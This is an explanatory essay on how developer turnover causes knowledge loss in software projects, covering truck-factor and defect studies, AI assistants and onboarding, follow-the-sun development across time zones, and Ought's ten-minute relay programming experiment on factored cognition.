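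Suppose an online shop's program waits two seconds before retrying a failed card payment. The code and its Git history show the wait and that a programmer named Priya added it, but not that the bank treats a faster retry as a second purchase, or that Priya first tried one second and charged forty customers twice. After she leaves, a colleague who wants a faster checkout thinks the delay is pointless and removes it.

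A comment next to the line would probably have prevented this. So would an automatic test that fails whenever the wait is too short, even if nobody remembered why the test was there. But Priya made hundreds of such decisions and could not know which ones a colleague would later want to reverse. Nassif and Robillard conclude in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* that even proper documentation cannot fully capture the reasons for every decision.

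### The truck factor

The truck factor is the smallest number of departures that would leave most of a project's files without anyone who knows them well. The name comes from asking how many developers a truck would have to hit before the project was in serious trouble. Here is an invented project with ten files:

| Files | Who knows them well |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Ana |
| 5 and 6 | Ana and Ben |
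| 7 | Ben |
| 8 | Ben and Chloe |
| 9 | Chloe |
| 10 | Dan |

If Ana leaves, nobody knows files 1 to 4, and if Ben leaves too, nobody knows files 1 to 7. No single departure would leave more than four files without an expert, so the truck factor is two. If Ana taught two of her four files to Chloe and the other two to Dan, it would take three departures to leave most of the files without an expert.

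The measure doesn't account for what the files do. If file 10 handles payments, losing Dan could be worse than losing Ana. Researchers also have to guess who knows what. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) inferred it from who created each file and how many of its changes each person made. This method misses a colleague who reviewed every change but wrote none.

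By that estimate, 57 percent of the 1,932 popular projects they studied had a truck factor of one, and another 25 percent had a factor of two. They then looked for projects that had lost all of these main developers, and counted a project as surviving if it later attracted a new main developer. Nourry and colleagues repeated the analysis with many smaller projects.

| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
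|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost all main developers at least once | 16% | 90% |
| Share of those that survived | 41% | 27% |

Popular projects probably keep and replace people more easily, but some of the gap comes from how the studies defined leaving. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone only if someone else was still contributing at least a year after that developer's last contribution. A project that everyone left at once would not count as having lost its developers, which lowers the 16 percent and raises the 41 percent. Nourry and colleagues counted anyone who had contributed nothing for a year as gone.

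In the 2019 study, a single new main developer rescued 86 percent of the surviving projects. About half of the surviving projects relied entirely on people who had contributed before the loss. Avelino and colleagues also asked the rescuers what had made the work difficult. Of the 27 who answered, seven mentioned lack of time, five trouble getting access to the main copy of the code, and only three lack of experience. These answers may understate how much of an obstacle lost knowledge is, because the survey reached only people who had succeeded and left out anyone who gave up after failing to understand the code.

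### Abandoned files

Most companies lose a few developers at a time rather than all of them. In 2016, Rigby, Zhou and colleagues measured these smaller losses at Avaya, a telecommunications company, and in Google's Chrome browser project in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*. They called a file abandoned once people who had left were the last to change at least 90 percent of its lines.

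The Avaya project lost an average of 209 files per quarter in this way, but the losses were very uneven. Rigby and colleagues estimated that the worst 5 percent of quarters would average 797 files, almost four times as many. That estimate is shaky because it extrapolates from only eight quarters, but the unevenness itself is better supported. Nassif and Robillard studied eight open-source projects, including the one behind Chrome, and found that the worst quarters were between 1.9 and 11.4 times as bad as the average. Such quarters may do disproportionate harm, because the colleagues who could have explained a leaver's code may be leaving too.

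Most people who take over abandoned files have already worked on the project. According to Wilson's (2021) review of a study by Rigby and colleagues, 81 percent of the developers who took over files at Avaya had at least a year's experience there, compared with 54 percent at Chrome. Newcomers to Chrome in their first quarter took over only 16 percent of the abandoned files there. Rigby and colleagues also tried to predict successors by looking at who had worked on related files. They named the right person 48 percent of the time at Avaya and 34 percent at Chrome, and estimated that having successors ready could reduce the expected loss by up to 15 percent.

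These figures measure how much code is at risk, not how much harm results. In seven of Nassif and Robillard's eight projects, at least a quarter of abandoned files were still abandoned two years later. The count does not distinguish between files that may work and need no attention and files that may need changes nobody dares to make.

### Departures, arrivals and defects

Studies of defects come closer to measuring harm, but two of the best known disagree about who causes it. *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (Aranda, 2011) reviews Audris Mockus's 2010 study of a large project at Avaya. Customers were more likely to report defects in software from parts of the organization that people had recently left. An influx of newcomers had no such effect. Measures of organizational change, which included more than departures, explained over 20 percent of the variation in how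 prone the code was to faults, although its technical complexity mattered more.

In 2015, Foucault, Palyart and colleagues reported almost the reverse in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*. They divided five open-source projects into modules and measured how much code newcomers, leavers and continuing developers each changed in every module over six-month periods. They then counted the bugs later fixed in each module, relative to its size. In three of the five projects, modules where newcomers had been more active clearly needed more fixes. Leavers' activity had no clear connection with fixes in any of the projects.

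The result for newcomers is weaker than it looks, because the activity of continuing developers was also associated with more fixes in four of the five projects. Modules that people change a lot may have more bugs, whoever changes them. Foucault and colleagues tried to separate the effect of newcomers from module size and other factors, but their statistical models gave no usable results. The finding on leavers does not rule out harm from departures. With only 23 to 60 modules per project, the data are compatible with fairly strong correlations, and a module that has lost its experts may show few fixes because nobody is left to find the bugs.

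Both studies could still be right. Aranda suggests that newcomers at Avaya may have done little damage because they started with simple tasks. In an open-source project, there may be nobody to assign them. Two of the most active newcomers to Ansible, one of the five projects, worked for a cloud computing company and wrote an extension for the company's storage service.

Results from version histories may also depend on the software that extracts the data. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated three influential studies of version histories with four tools. In one study, the choice of tool changed the overall conclusion.

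### Troubled projects also lose people

Even a solid link between departures and defects would not show that the departures caused the defects. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015) point out in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* that layoffs were common at Avaya during Mockus's study and that the company was experimenting with outsourcing. The same cuts could have driven people out and left those who remained too little time for testing. Volunteers also leave projects because of toxic behavior or lack of support, and these problems might harm the code even if everybody stayed.

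*Incubation and Beyond* (2025) reports that code quality was more stable despite turnover in projects that had graduated from the Apache Software Foundation's incubator than in projects that had been retired. Established working practices may have protected the graduated projects, but those projects probably had other advantages too, which makes the effect of the practices hard to isolate.

The best attempt to isolate the effect of departures is *How Does Core Contributor Disengagement Impact Open Source Project Activity?* by Chen, Stol and colleagues (2026). They collected data on 50,804 projects and looked for weeks in which at least one core contributor stopped contributing for more than a year. They matched each affected project with up to five others that had followed a similar trend over the previous 12 weeks but had lost nobody around that time. For example, if a project went from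 20 accepted changes a week to 19 while its matches went from 20 to 21, the estimated effect of the departure would be a loss of two changes a week, or about 10 percent.

Chen and colleagues found something close to this. Over the next 12 weeks, projects accepted about 10 percent fewer changes than expected. The share of proposals they accepted fell by only 0.3 percent, and they processed accepted changes about 4 percent faster. The researchers could not tell whether the extra speed came from efficiency or less careful review.

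The matching makes it less likely that the result is explained by projects already in decline, but it can't rule out a sudden shared cause, such as a sponsor's decision to withdraw. The 10 percent figure covers all accepted changes, including the leavers' own, so it doesn't measure lost knowledge. The total would fall when leavers stopped submitting changes, even if everyone else worked as before.

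The number of accepted changes fell less after the longest-serving contributors left than after others did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if lost knowledge were the main problem. Processing may have slowed down, which would fit a loss of knowledge, but Chen and colleagues contradict themselves, reporting longer processing times in their abstract and shorter ones in their discussion.

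### What newcomers cost

When a developer leaves and is replaced, the project also loses time to ramp-up, the period before the newcomer is as productive as an established developer. Orientation is only the first part of this period. The classic statement of the problem is Brooks's law, which is about adding people rather than replacing them. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

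Whether adding people delays a project depends on how much work is left. If five programmers have 20 person-weeks of work left, they will finish in four weeks. Suppose their manager adds two newcomers, who produce nothing for four weeks and each take up half of an experienced colleague's time. The team then does only 16 person-weeks of work in those four weeks, and all seven people, now fully productive, need about three more working days to finish. In this example, adding the newcomers saves time only if more than 30 person-weeks of work remain. With 60 left, they would bring the finish forward from 12 weeks to just over 10.

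Coordination makes the result somewhat worse. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other, so five people form 10 pairs and seven form 21.

Managers can limit the risk to quality by giving newcomers easy work, as Avaya may have done, but experienced colleagues then have to take on the leaver's difficult files as well as their own. This extra work causes delays, which a count of defects would not measure.

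### Do AI assistants shorten the ramp-up?

The most direct evidence comes from DX, a company that sells software for measuring developers' productivity. DX's *AI cuts onboarding time in half for new hires in the enterprise* measures how long new hires at six multinational companies took to make their tenth accepted change. In some of the companies, those who used no AI took 91 days and those who used it every day took 49. DX (2026) reports that the time new hires needed to get up to speed had fallen further in a sample of 400 companies.

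New hires who use AI daily may differ in other ways from those who don't. The measure also counts only output, and an assistant that writes code faster would help even a ten-year veteran reach ten changes sooner. The figures therefore show that newcomers start producing earlier, but not that they understand the project earlier.

Experiments avoid the bias that arises when developers choose for themselves whether to use AI. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers worked on a program with unfamiliar tools, and those with an AI assistant had a median completion time 30.7 percent shorter than those without. The assistant made it easier to get started. Other developers then took over the resulting code without AI. The researchers suspected that those who inherited larger solutions needed longer to find their way around, so some of the time AI saves the first developer may be lost by the next.

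Earlier trials found that AI assistants helped most among developers who were least familiar with the code. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes a trial with 4,867 developers in which AI raised productivity by 26 percent on average, mostly among juniors, while seniors who knew their code gained little or nothing. In another trial, AI slowed experienced open-source developers by 19 percent in their own projects. We would expect this pattern if assistants partly replace familiarity with the code, but juniors also have less general experience, which could explain it equally well.

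The finding of a slowdown is also out of date. METR (2026), the research organization that ran that trial, believes AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026. It could not measure the gain reliably, partly because many developers were no longer willing to take part if they had to work without AI.

*LACY* (2026), which proposes guided tours of code for newcomers, argues that AI gives more help to people who already know a project. It cites a study in which experienced contributors using AI offered expert-level insights 70 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for less experienced ones. But experienced contributors would presumably offer more of these insights even without AI, so the gap does not show who benefits more from AI.

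AI may also make knowledge loss harder to detect. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) argues that AI-generated code invalidates measures of knowledge based on authorship, such as the truck factor. If a model writes a file and a developer approves it after a quick look, the version history may name the developer as its author. The truck factor would then count the developer as an expert on code that nobody on the team had ever understood. An assistant, or an agent that reads the whole repository at the start of each session, can explain what such a file does, but it can't recover a reason like Priya's unless somebody wrote it down.

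### Colleagues who know each other

Turnover also breaks up working relationships, which no repository records. In *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009) studied teams at an Indian software services company. They defined team familiarity as the average number of times each member had worked with every other member. Teams with higher familiarity performed better, as did teams whose members had spent longer in their roles, but years at the company had no consistent effect. A long-serving employee is therefore not necessarily a good replacement for a familiar colleague.

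Huckman and Staats (2013), in *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact*, report that across 1,004 projects at Wipro, when familiarity was 50 percent higher, teams produced 19 percent fewer defects and strayed 30 percent less from their budgets. The researchers suggest several reasons, including that familiar colleagues know when to communicate and who knows what. Managers may also keep their best people together, in which case talent would explain some of the difference.

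One departure disrupts a small team more than a large one. Replacing one person breaks three of the six pairs of colleagues in a team of four, but nine of the 45 in a team of ten.

Huckman and Staats also cite a figure that 73 percent of commercial aviation incidents happened on a crew's first day of flying together. As with air traffic controllers' first half hour, that number means little without knowing how much of all flying takes place on such days. A more useful comparison comes from a NASA study they mention, in which tired crews who knew each other made about half as many errors as rested crews who did not. Familiarity may therefore sometimes matter more than rest, although these crews were familiar with each other and not with a half-finished task.

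*Unpacking Team Familiarity*, a later study of a large Indian software company, found that colleagues' familiarity with each other improved performance significantly more when they had gained it working in the same location than when they had gained it working from different ones. This could put companies that pass work between distant sites every day at a disadvantage.

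## Follow-the-sun software development

In follow-the-sun development, some companies deliberately pass unfinished code between distant sites every day. Each site works on a task during its own office hours, then hands it to a site where the day is just beginning, so work can continue around the clock without night shifts. London, San Francisco and Singapore, for example, are eight hours apart in winter. When a programmer in London stops at five in the afternoon, it is nine in the morning in San Francisco, and when programmers there stop at five, it is nine the next morning in Singapore.

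Ordinary distributed development also uses several sites, but each owns a separate part of the program, so handoffs are rare. London might write the payment system while Singapore writes the search page. In a case study by Herbsleb and Grinter, the hardest part of a distributed project was fitting the components together, largely because informal communication between the sites had broken down.

Kroll, Richardson and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Evidence in Follow the Sun Software Development*, also distinguish follow-the-sun, which is meant to finish a project sooner, from round-the-clock work, which provides 24-hour coverage, such as a help desk that moves between continents. One definition they cite requires the project to actually finish sooner, which would make every follow-the-sun project a success. For their review, they looked instead for projects that handed on unfinished work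 daily.

### Finishing sooner at a higher cost

In theory, two sites could cut the duration of a project by 50 percent and three sites by 67 percent, according to Kroll and colleagues. Those figures assume that handoffs cost nothing. Suppose instead that each eight-hour shift loses *h* hours to writing and reading handoff notes, and that a share *p* of shifts is wasted because the receiver misunderstood what to do. Each shift then produces (8 − *h*)(1 − *p*) useful hours on average. There are three shifts a day, and a single site would produce eight useful hours, so

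speed-up = 3(8 − *h*)(1 − *p*) / 8.

With one hour lost per shift and a fifth of shifts wasted, the speed-up is 3 × 7 × 0.8 / 8 = 2.1. But the company pays for three times as many hours each day, so labor per unit of output rises by 43 percent (3 / 2.1 = 1.43). The table applies the formula to a job that would take one developer at one site 30 working days.

| Hours lost per shift | Shifts wasted | Speed-up | Days to finish | Extra labor |
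|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0 | 10.0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2.5 | 11.9 | 19% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.1 | 14.3 | 43% |
| 2 | 30% | 1.6 | 19.0 | 90% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.9 | 33.3 | 233% |

The scheme can therefore waste a lot of work and still finish sooner than a single site would. With one hour lost per shift, about 62 percent of shifts would have to be wasted before three sites became slower than one. But any loss increases the total labor required.

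These values of *h* and *p* are illustrations, and the formula may overstate the speed-up. It assumes that a misunderstanding wastes one shift. If somebody then needs another shift to undo the damage, the share of shifts lost rises from one fifth to two fifths, and the speed-up falls from 2.1 to 1.6. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the time a lone developer needs each morning to get back into the work.

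Using more labor does not necessarily raise the wage bill. At a speed-up of 2.1, the job costs less than it would at the home site alone if wages at the other two sites are below 55 percent of the home wage. But a company that only wanted to save money could give the whole job to one of the cheaper sites and avoid the handoffs.

The formula also compares three developers with one. If three developers at a single site could work in parallel at more than 70 percent efficiency, they would finish sooner than three who took turns. Follow-the-sun therefore makes most sense for work that people cannot do in parallel.

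Spreading a fixed number of developers around the world adds no working hours. Carmel, Espinosa and Dubinsky (2010), in *"Follow the Sun" Workflow in Global Software Development*, conclude that it shortens a project only if easier coordination within each site and higher personal productivity outweigh the extra coordination between sites. For example, nine developers in one office form 36 pairs who may need to talk, while three offices of three contain only nine such pairs but have to hand work off to each other.

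### How long work takes across several sites

The best-known measurements of delay come from ordinary distributed development. In *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, Herbsleb and Mockus (2003) measured the time from the first edit to the last for every change that two departments of the telecommunications company Lucent made to their software between July 1997 and July 1999.

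| | First department | Second department |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Britain, Germany, India | United States, Ireland |
| Changes | 2,227 | 4,974 |
| Average time when one site was involved | 5 days | 7 days |
| Average time when several sites were involved | 12.7 days | 18 days |

In both departments, changes that involved several sites took about two and a half times as long as changes made at a single site. When Herbsleb and Mockus controlled for the number of people involved, the size of the change and other factors, the number of sites no longer had a significant effect on how long a change took. Changes across sites involved more people, and changes with more people took longer.

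Distance could still cause delays, because it may be the reason more people were needed. Herbsleb and Mockus suggest that a developer who cannot find the right expert abroad may recruit several colleagues who each know part of the answer. But the delay may also partly explain the number of sites. A stubborn bug has more time to draw in people from elsewhere, just as a long hospital stay has more chances to include a change of doctor. The researchers adjusted for how much code a change touched, which is not the same as how hard the change was.

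The study also cannot show how much of the delay came from time zones. The two largest sites in the first department were in Britain and Germany, which are only an hour apart. In a survey of that department, staff reported waiting for people at other sites about as often as for people at their own, but the waits averaged 2.4 days for other sites and 0.9 days for their own. A time difference alone should rarely delay a single answer by more than a day. Herbsleb and Mockus also cite research in which people whose offices were 30 meters apart talked to each other roughly as rarely as people many miles apart.

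Newer evidence suggests that large time differences are a disadvantage. Looi and Szepan (2026), in *Outsourcing in Global Software Development*, surveyed 80 customers of foreign software suppliers and interviewed six of them. Customers whose suppliers were within five hours' time difference reported better quality, fewer communication problems and less trouble keeping to schedule than customers with more distant suppliers. These are customers' own judgments, and the study did not take cultural differences into account. For an American company, suppliers in Argentina and India differ in culture as well as time zone.

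None of these delays can be used directly in the speed-up formula. In ordinary distributed development, work often stops while somebody waits for an answer, whereas in follow-the-sun somebody is always working on the task. But the receiver may still need an answer from a sender who has gone home. Suppose the programmer in San Francisco finds a puzzling line in London's code at eleven in the morning. Its author left two hours ago and will be back in 14 hours, when Singapore will have finished its shift too. The programmer can guess, which risks wasting the shift, or work on something else, which leaves this task untouched until the next shift.

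Longer working days would give the sites some time to talk. *Working Around the Clock* measures the overlap between sites using a standard day that may run from eight in the morning to six in the evening. Sites eight hours apart would then share two hours. But Kroll and colleagues note that people who work across time zones often have calls very late at night or very early in the morning. This brings back some of the tiredness the scheme is supposed to avoid.

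### Separated pairs in the laboratory

An experiment can vary the time difference while keeping distance, language and culture the same. Espinosa, Nan and Carmel (2015), in *Temporal Distance, Communication Patterns, and Task Performance in Teams*, had 132 pairs of people reproduce simple maps over four 15-minute "workdays". In about two thirds of the pairs, one person had the maps and told the other by text chat what to draw. In the rest, both had the maps and wrote drawing instructions together. The researchers randomly assigned each pair to overlap for all, two thirds, one third or none of the workday.

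Pairs further apart in time worked faster but less accurately. The average pair finished about seven of 12 maps. After adjustment for the type of task and other differences, pairs with no overlap finished about 2.3 more maps than pairs who worked at the same time. The separated pairs also placed about 26 places lower in an accuracy ranking of some 130, but most pairs made very few mistakes, so a few errors could move a pair a long way down the list.

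The chat logs help explain the loss of accuracy. Separated pairs had fewer back-and-forth exchanges, and so fewer chances to clarify instructions. Once Espinosa and colleagues accounted for communication, the difference in accuracy almost vanished. Their summary also describes the link with speed as much weaker, but their figures show that the speed advantage did not shrink.

This is less encouraging for follow-the-sun than it sounds. Each person seems to have had the same amount of working time whatever the overlap, so separated pairs would have needed longer by the clock. If so, the extra maps show that people got more done per hour of work, perhaps because nobody interrupted them, but not that they finished sooner. That higher productivity could still help make up for the drawbacks of handoffs. In most pairs, however, one person gave instructions and the other drew, so neither had to take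 over the other's half-finished thinking the way the programmer in San Francisco does.

The benefit may also depend on the size of the time difference. *Communication and Performance across Time Zones* (Nan, Espinosa and Carmel, 2009) reports an earlier phase that used only the simplest maps. In that phase, a little separation made pairs slower and more separation made them faster. If software teams behave the same way, a company with a small time difference might do better to have everyone work the same hours.

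### Attempts in industry

*The Use of Information Systems in Collocated and Distributed Teams* (Seshasai, Malter and Gupta, 2007) reports the closest thing to a test in a real company. The study followed two seven-person teams at IBM through 2004 as they built two parts of the same software package. One team worked at a single American site, and the other was split between the United States and India, ten time zones apart.

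| | Split team | Single-site team |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to resolve a problem report | 113.8 | 120.7 |
| Actions on problem reports per week | 76.5 | 70.1 |
| People who updated each problem report | 3.25 | 1.74 |
| Developers per piece of code | 1.10 | 1.63 |
| Code changes before a major deadline | 84.1 | 14.1 |

The researchers concluded that the two teams performed about equally well, and that the split team cost less because wages were lower in India. The split team also kept better records of its decisions, which the researchers attributed to the distance. But it made six times as many code changes just before the deadline, possibly because it was using code changes to resolve issues that the other team had resolved by talking.

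The study does not show that follow-the-sun saves time. Both teams had the same number of people and the same 12-month schedule, so the comparison could not show whether either would have finished earlier. Seshasai and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the split team worked only two shifts a day instead of three. With one team of each kind, a single outstanding developer could have changed the result. Two of the researchers had proposed the scheme themselves.

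The split team may not have handed over much code. Pieces of code had an average of 1.10 developers each, so most must have had only one. Problem reports passed between several people, but most of the programming looks like ordinary distributed development, in which people own separate parts.

Most companies that tried full follow-the-sun development have given it up. *An Initial Framework for Researching Follow the Sun Software* reports that IBM and the Indian company Infosys abandoned it because it was too difficult to put into practice. In 2010 the Brazilian company Politec and Mitsubishi announced their own attempt, aimed at Japanese customers. Carmel, Dubinsky and Espinosa (2009), in *Follow the sun software development*, describe the approach as "practiced rarely and misunderstood often", although companies were sending plenty of other software work abroad.

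Abandonment is weak evidence about speed, since a company might drop a scheme that saved time because it cost too much or its staff disliked it. The published research does little to settle whether follow-the-sun development saves time. Kroll and colleagues found 57 papers from 1990 to 2017, covering 32 studies, and classified only five of the papers as evaluations of a method in practice. They also cite an experiment in which working speed rose, on average, with the number of sites in the daily cycle.

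### Which work suits the scheme

Seshasai and colleagues recommend follow-the-sun for work whose stages must happen in order and that has natural breaks where one shift can hand over to the next. Developers must also be willing to let others change their work. The order requirement makes sense because stages that could happen at the same time would usually be better done in parallel. The requirement for breaks is harder to meet, because a programmer may be halfway through an idea when the shift ends, and stopping earlier at a natural break could waste an hour or more.

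Teams can avoid handing over unfinished work by waiting until the end of a stage. Herbsleb and Mockus mention organizations that finish a design at one site and send it to another for coding. The second site starts from a complete design, much like a mechanic starting a repair that nobody else has touched. But if the design takes three weeks, work still stops every night during that time, so the company gives up most of the time it hoped to save.

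Follow-the-sun development suits urgent problems better, because a few hours saved may be worth far more than the extra labor. Members of IBM's split team said they could keep work going around the clock by sharing short tasks that needed immediate attention. Seshasai and colleagues report that Fujitsu uses local, continental and global teams to support critical computer systems day and night, but they give no figures on how well this works.

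When a website is down, the alternative to a handoff is often to keep an engineer up all night or wake a colleague. A handoff may therefore be better overall, even if it loses some information.

Handing over a live outage combines the problems of the control room and the hangar. The receiver can see on the monitoring screens which servers are failing, but not which explanations the sender has already ruled out. The sender may also have left something half done. Suppose an engineer in London turns off automatic backups to test whether they are overloading a database, then goes home without mentioning it. An engineer in San Francisco could fix the outage and leave the backups off for weeks. A shared log of every change would help, as a work card would have in Houston. The receiver could also join the sender's call half an hour before the shift change and listen to the work in progress, as an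 incoming air traffic controller does.

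## Ten-minute shifts: the relay programming experiment

In the autumn of 2018 Ought, a nonprofit research group, ran an experiment in which programmers handed over their work after ten minutes, rather than after a full working day as follow-the-sun programmers do. Each player received a mathematical problem, a shared document for notes and a shared editor for code. When the time was up the player left, and someone who had seen none of the earlier work took over. A relay ended when somebody's program produced the right answer. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked on them for 48 hours and solved four.

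The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematical insight and a working program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Ought expected a player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem, so hardly anyone was likely to finish in one turn.

### Thinking in small pieces

Ought was exploring factored cognition, the idea of breaking complex thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a hard question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you get its answer at once. If every copy can call on 100 more, you have 10,000 assistants at the second level and a million at the third. The hypothesis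 is that people could solve complex problems this way even if nobody thinks for more than 15 minutes.

This only works if people can cut a problem into tasks that someone can do without knowing what they are for, such as writing a function that quickly tests whether a number is prime. Finding out why the program gives the wrong answer doesn't qualify, because whoever takes it on has to understand both the problem and the program.

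Ought was interested in training AI. Developers can record people doing many small steps, train a model to imitate the steps, and then apply the model repeatedly to do larger tasks. As with Carlsmith's short-term AIs, the method may not be competitive if splitting the work makes it much slower.

The relay was a loose test of the hypothesis. Players saw the whole problem, and Ought let them divide it as they liked because it wanted to see which strategies they would invent. A failed relay doesn't refute the hypothesis, since a better division of the same problem might have worked.

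### How much slower was the relay?

Ought published times for ten of the 40 problems, with estimates of how long one person would have needed.

| Problems | Relay time | Estimated time for one person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 solved | 240 minutes | 141 minutes | 1.7 |
| 6 unsolved | 1,230 minutes | 255 minutes | 4.8, without an answer |
| All 10 | 1,470 minutes | 396 minutes | 3.7, with six unfinished |

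The ratio of 1.7 understates the extra time relays took because it covers only the problems they solved. The unsolved problems were not much harder by Ought's estimates, at about 43 minutes each for one person, compared with 35 for the solved ones. But players spent an average of 205 minutes on each unsolved problem and 60 on each solved one. The ratio for all ten problems, 3.7, is also too low, because the six unsolved ones would have taken more time to finish.

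However, "four out of 40" makes the method look worse than it was. The 30 problems without published times got the remaining 23 or so hours, an average of fewer than five turns each. Many of those relays probably ended for lack of players before anyone could tell whether they would succeed.

The relay may also have contributed little to some of the successes. According to a second-hand account from one participant, one player, often the same one, usually ended up ignoring the notes and solving the whole problem in a single turn. That can't be true of every success, because players solved a problem called Prize Strings in three turns by building on each other's work.

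The solo times are estimates, and nobody gave the same problems to comparable programmers working alone. Ought (2018) adds that the players' skill varied widely and that some could not have solved the problems alone, so it is hard to tell which failures were due to splitting the work. Most players also took part only a few times, and they needed several attempts to learn to make a small contribution and leave the work in good order for the next player rather than get as far as possible themselves. Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

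Experienced players might have done much better, but Ought's later work gives this only limited support. In 2019 it ran a game in which people judged competing answers to reading questions by asking smaller questions. Ought expected good strategies to emerge as more people tried to win, but according to its *What we do and why* (2019), they did not, and its staff decided to devise strategies themselves. Twenty-two people worked on one question for more than two months without reaching an answer. However, judging answers is a different task from programming, and those players were also still learning.

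A sister experiment in 2018 found a larger slowdown than the solved relays. Participants divided reading comprehension questions into trees of smaller questions, usually with 90 seconds for each piece. Ought reports that questions one person could answer in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, or at least six times as long. However, participants delegated parts of a question instead of passing work along a chain. Ought came to think that the frantic pace made the problems harder than necessary, and that limiting how much each person could read and write would be better.

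### Clear next steps and a surviving bug

One relay player recalled making the most progress when the notes gave a clear next step. On a problem about prime numbers, earlier players had worked out that they needed a fast test for primes, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. In other relays, the same player opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but not what to do next, and reading it sometimes took the whole turn.

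Players found some remedies themselves. They labeled their notes with square brackets and crossed out dead ends so the next player could see what to skip. In one relay, several players spent their turns tidying the document and writing out next steps. Ought also found it useful to restate the problem in simpler terms and to write tests for parts of the solution. In an experiment in *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026), notes also saved work for AI coding agents, cutting a successor's steps by 20 to 46 percent.

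The longest relay, with 41 players, was on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. The task was to count numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighboring digits differ by one. The players made substantial progress, but one line still contained a bug when the last player finished. The program recorded which digits had appeared in each number, and the faulty line marked the first digit as absent. In 9876543210, for example, the 9 appears only at the front, so the program would have treated it as missing and left the number out.

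Each new player could have spotted the bug with fresh eyes, but had little time left to question the code after working out what it did. A test would have required less understanding. Exactly one ten-digit number, 9876543210, meets the conditions, so any player could have run the program on ten-digit numbers and checked that it counted one. With the bug, the program should have returned zero.

Players in this relay also didn't know the person whose code they inherited, so it was hard to judge how far to trust it. Rechecking all of it would have left no time to add anything, but any mistakes in the parts a player didn't recheck would have been passed on.

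### A model of orientation time

A simple model shows why some relays finish quickly and others hardly move. Suppose each turn lasts *L* minutes, every player needs *t* minutes of orientation, and the problem requires *W* minutes of useful work. Each turn then contributes *L* − *t* useful minutes, so the chain needs *W*/(*L* − *t*) turns and

total time = *WL*/(*L* − *t*).

The table applies this to ten-minute turns and a problem that needs 30 minutes of useful work.

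| Orientation per turn | Useful work per turn | Turns needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 | 30 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 6 | 60 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 15 | 150 minutes |
| 9 minutes | 1 minute | 30 | 300 minutes |
| 10 minutes | None | – | Never finishes |

Each extra minute of orientation adds much more to the total time as *t* approaches *L*. Going from four minutes to five adds ten minutes, while going from eight to nine adds 150.

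If we take Ought's solo estimates as *W*, the solved problems correspond to about four minutes of orientation per turn and the unsolved ones to at least eight. The first figure rises to about five if we allow for the time a person working alone spends reading the problem once. These figures are not measurements of orientation, because repeated work, bugs and weak players would raise them too. But they show that a modest difference in orientation time between problems would have been enough to produce such different results.

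So far *t* has been constant, but each player adds notes and code, so the next has more to read. Suppose the first player needs two minutes of orientation and each later player needs one minute more than the one before.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation (minutes) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Useful work (minutes) | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
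| Useful work so far | 8 | 15 | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 | 35 | 36 | 36 |

Players need five turns to finish a problem that takes 30 minutes of useful work. They never finish one that takes 40 minutes, however many join, because from the ninth turn on each player spends the whole turn reading. A modest difference in difficulty can therefore determine whether a relay succeeds.

Tidying the notes can get the chain past this limit. Suppose the sixth player spends the three minutes left after reading on shortening the notes instead of working on the problem, so that the seventh player needs only three minutes of orientation. The seventh player then does seven minutes of useful work, which brings the total to 37 minutes, more than the untidied chain would ever reach.

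Longer turns help too. Even if each turn added two minutes of reading instead of one, a chain with 20-minute turns could do 90 minutes of useful work before it stalled, two and a half times as much.

Mesoudi (2011) makes a similar argument about science and technology in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*. In Mesoudi's simulations, each generation has a fixed amount of effort to divide between learning what earlier generations knew and adding to it. Knowledge grows until learning it takes all the effort. As evidence that learning is taking more effort over time, Mesoudi cites a study in which the most likely age for scientists and inventors to make a major advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000. But even at 38 they had many working years left, so science was still a long way from the point where knowledge stops growing in the model.

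### Ten minutes compared with a normal shift

Ten minutes is very short for programming. Parnin and Rugaber's *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* analyzed recordings of 85 programmers at work. In sessions where they edited code, the programmers made their first edit within a minute only 10 percent of the time, and about 30 percent of the time they took more than half an hour. They spent some of that time on debugging or other useful work, not just orientation. But they were mostly returning to code they already knew, which a relay player never does.

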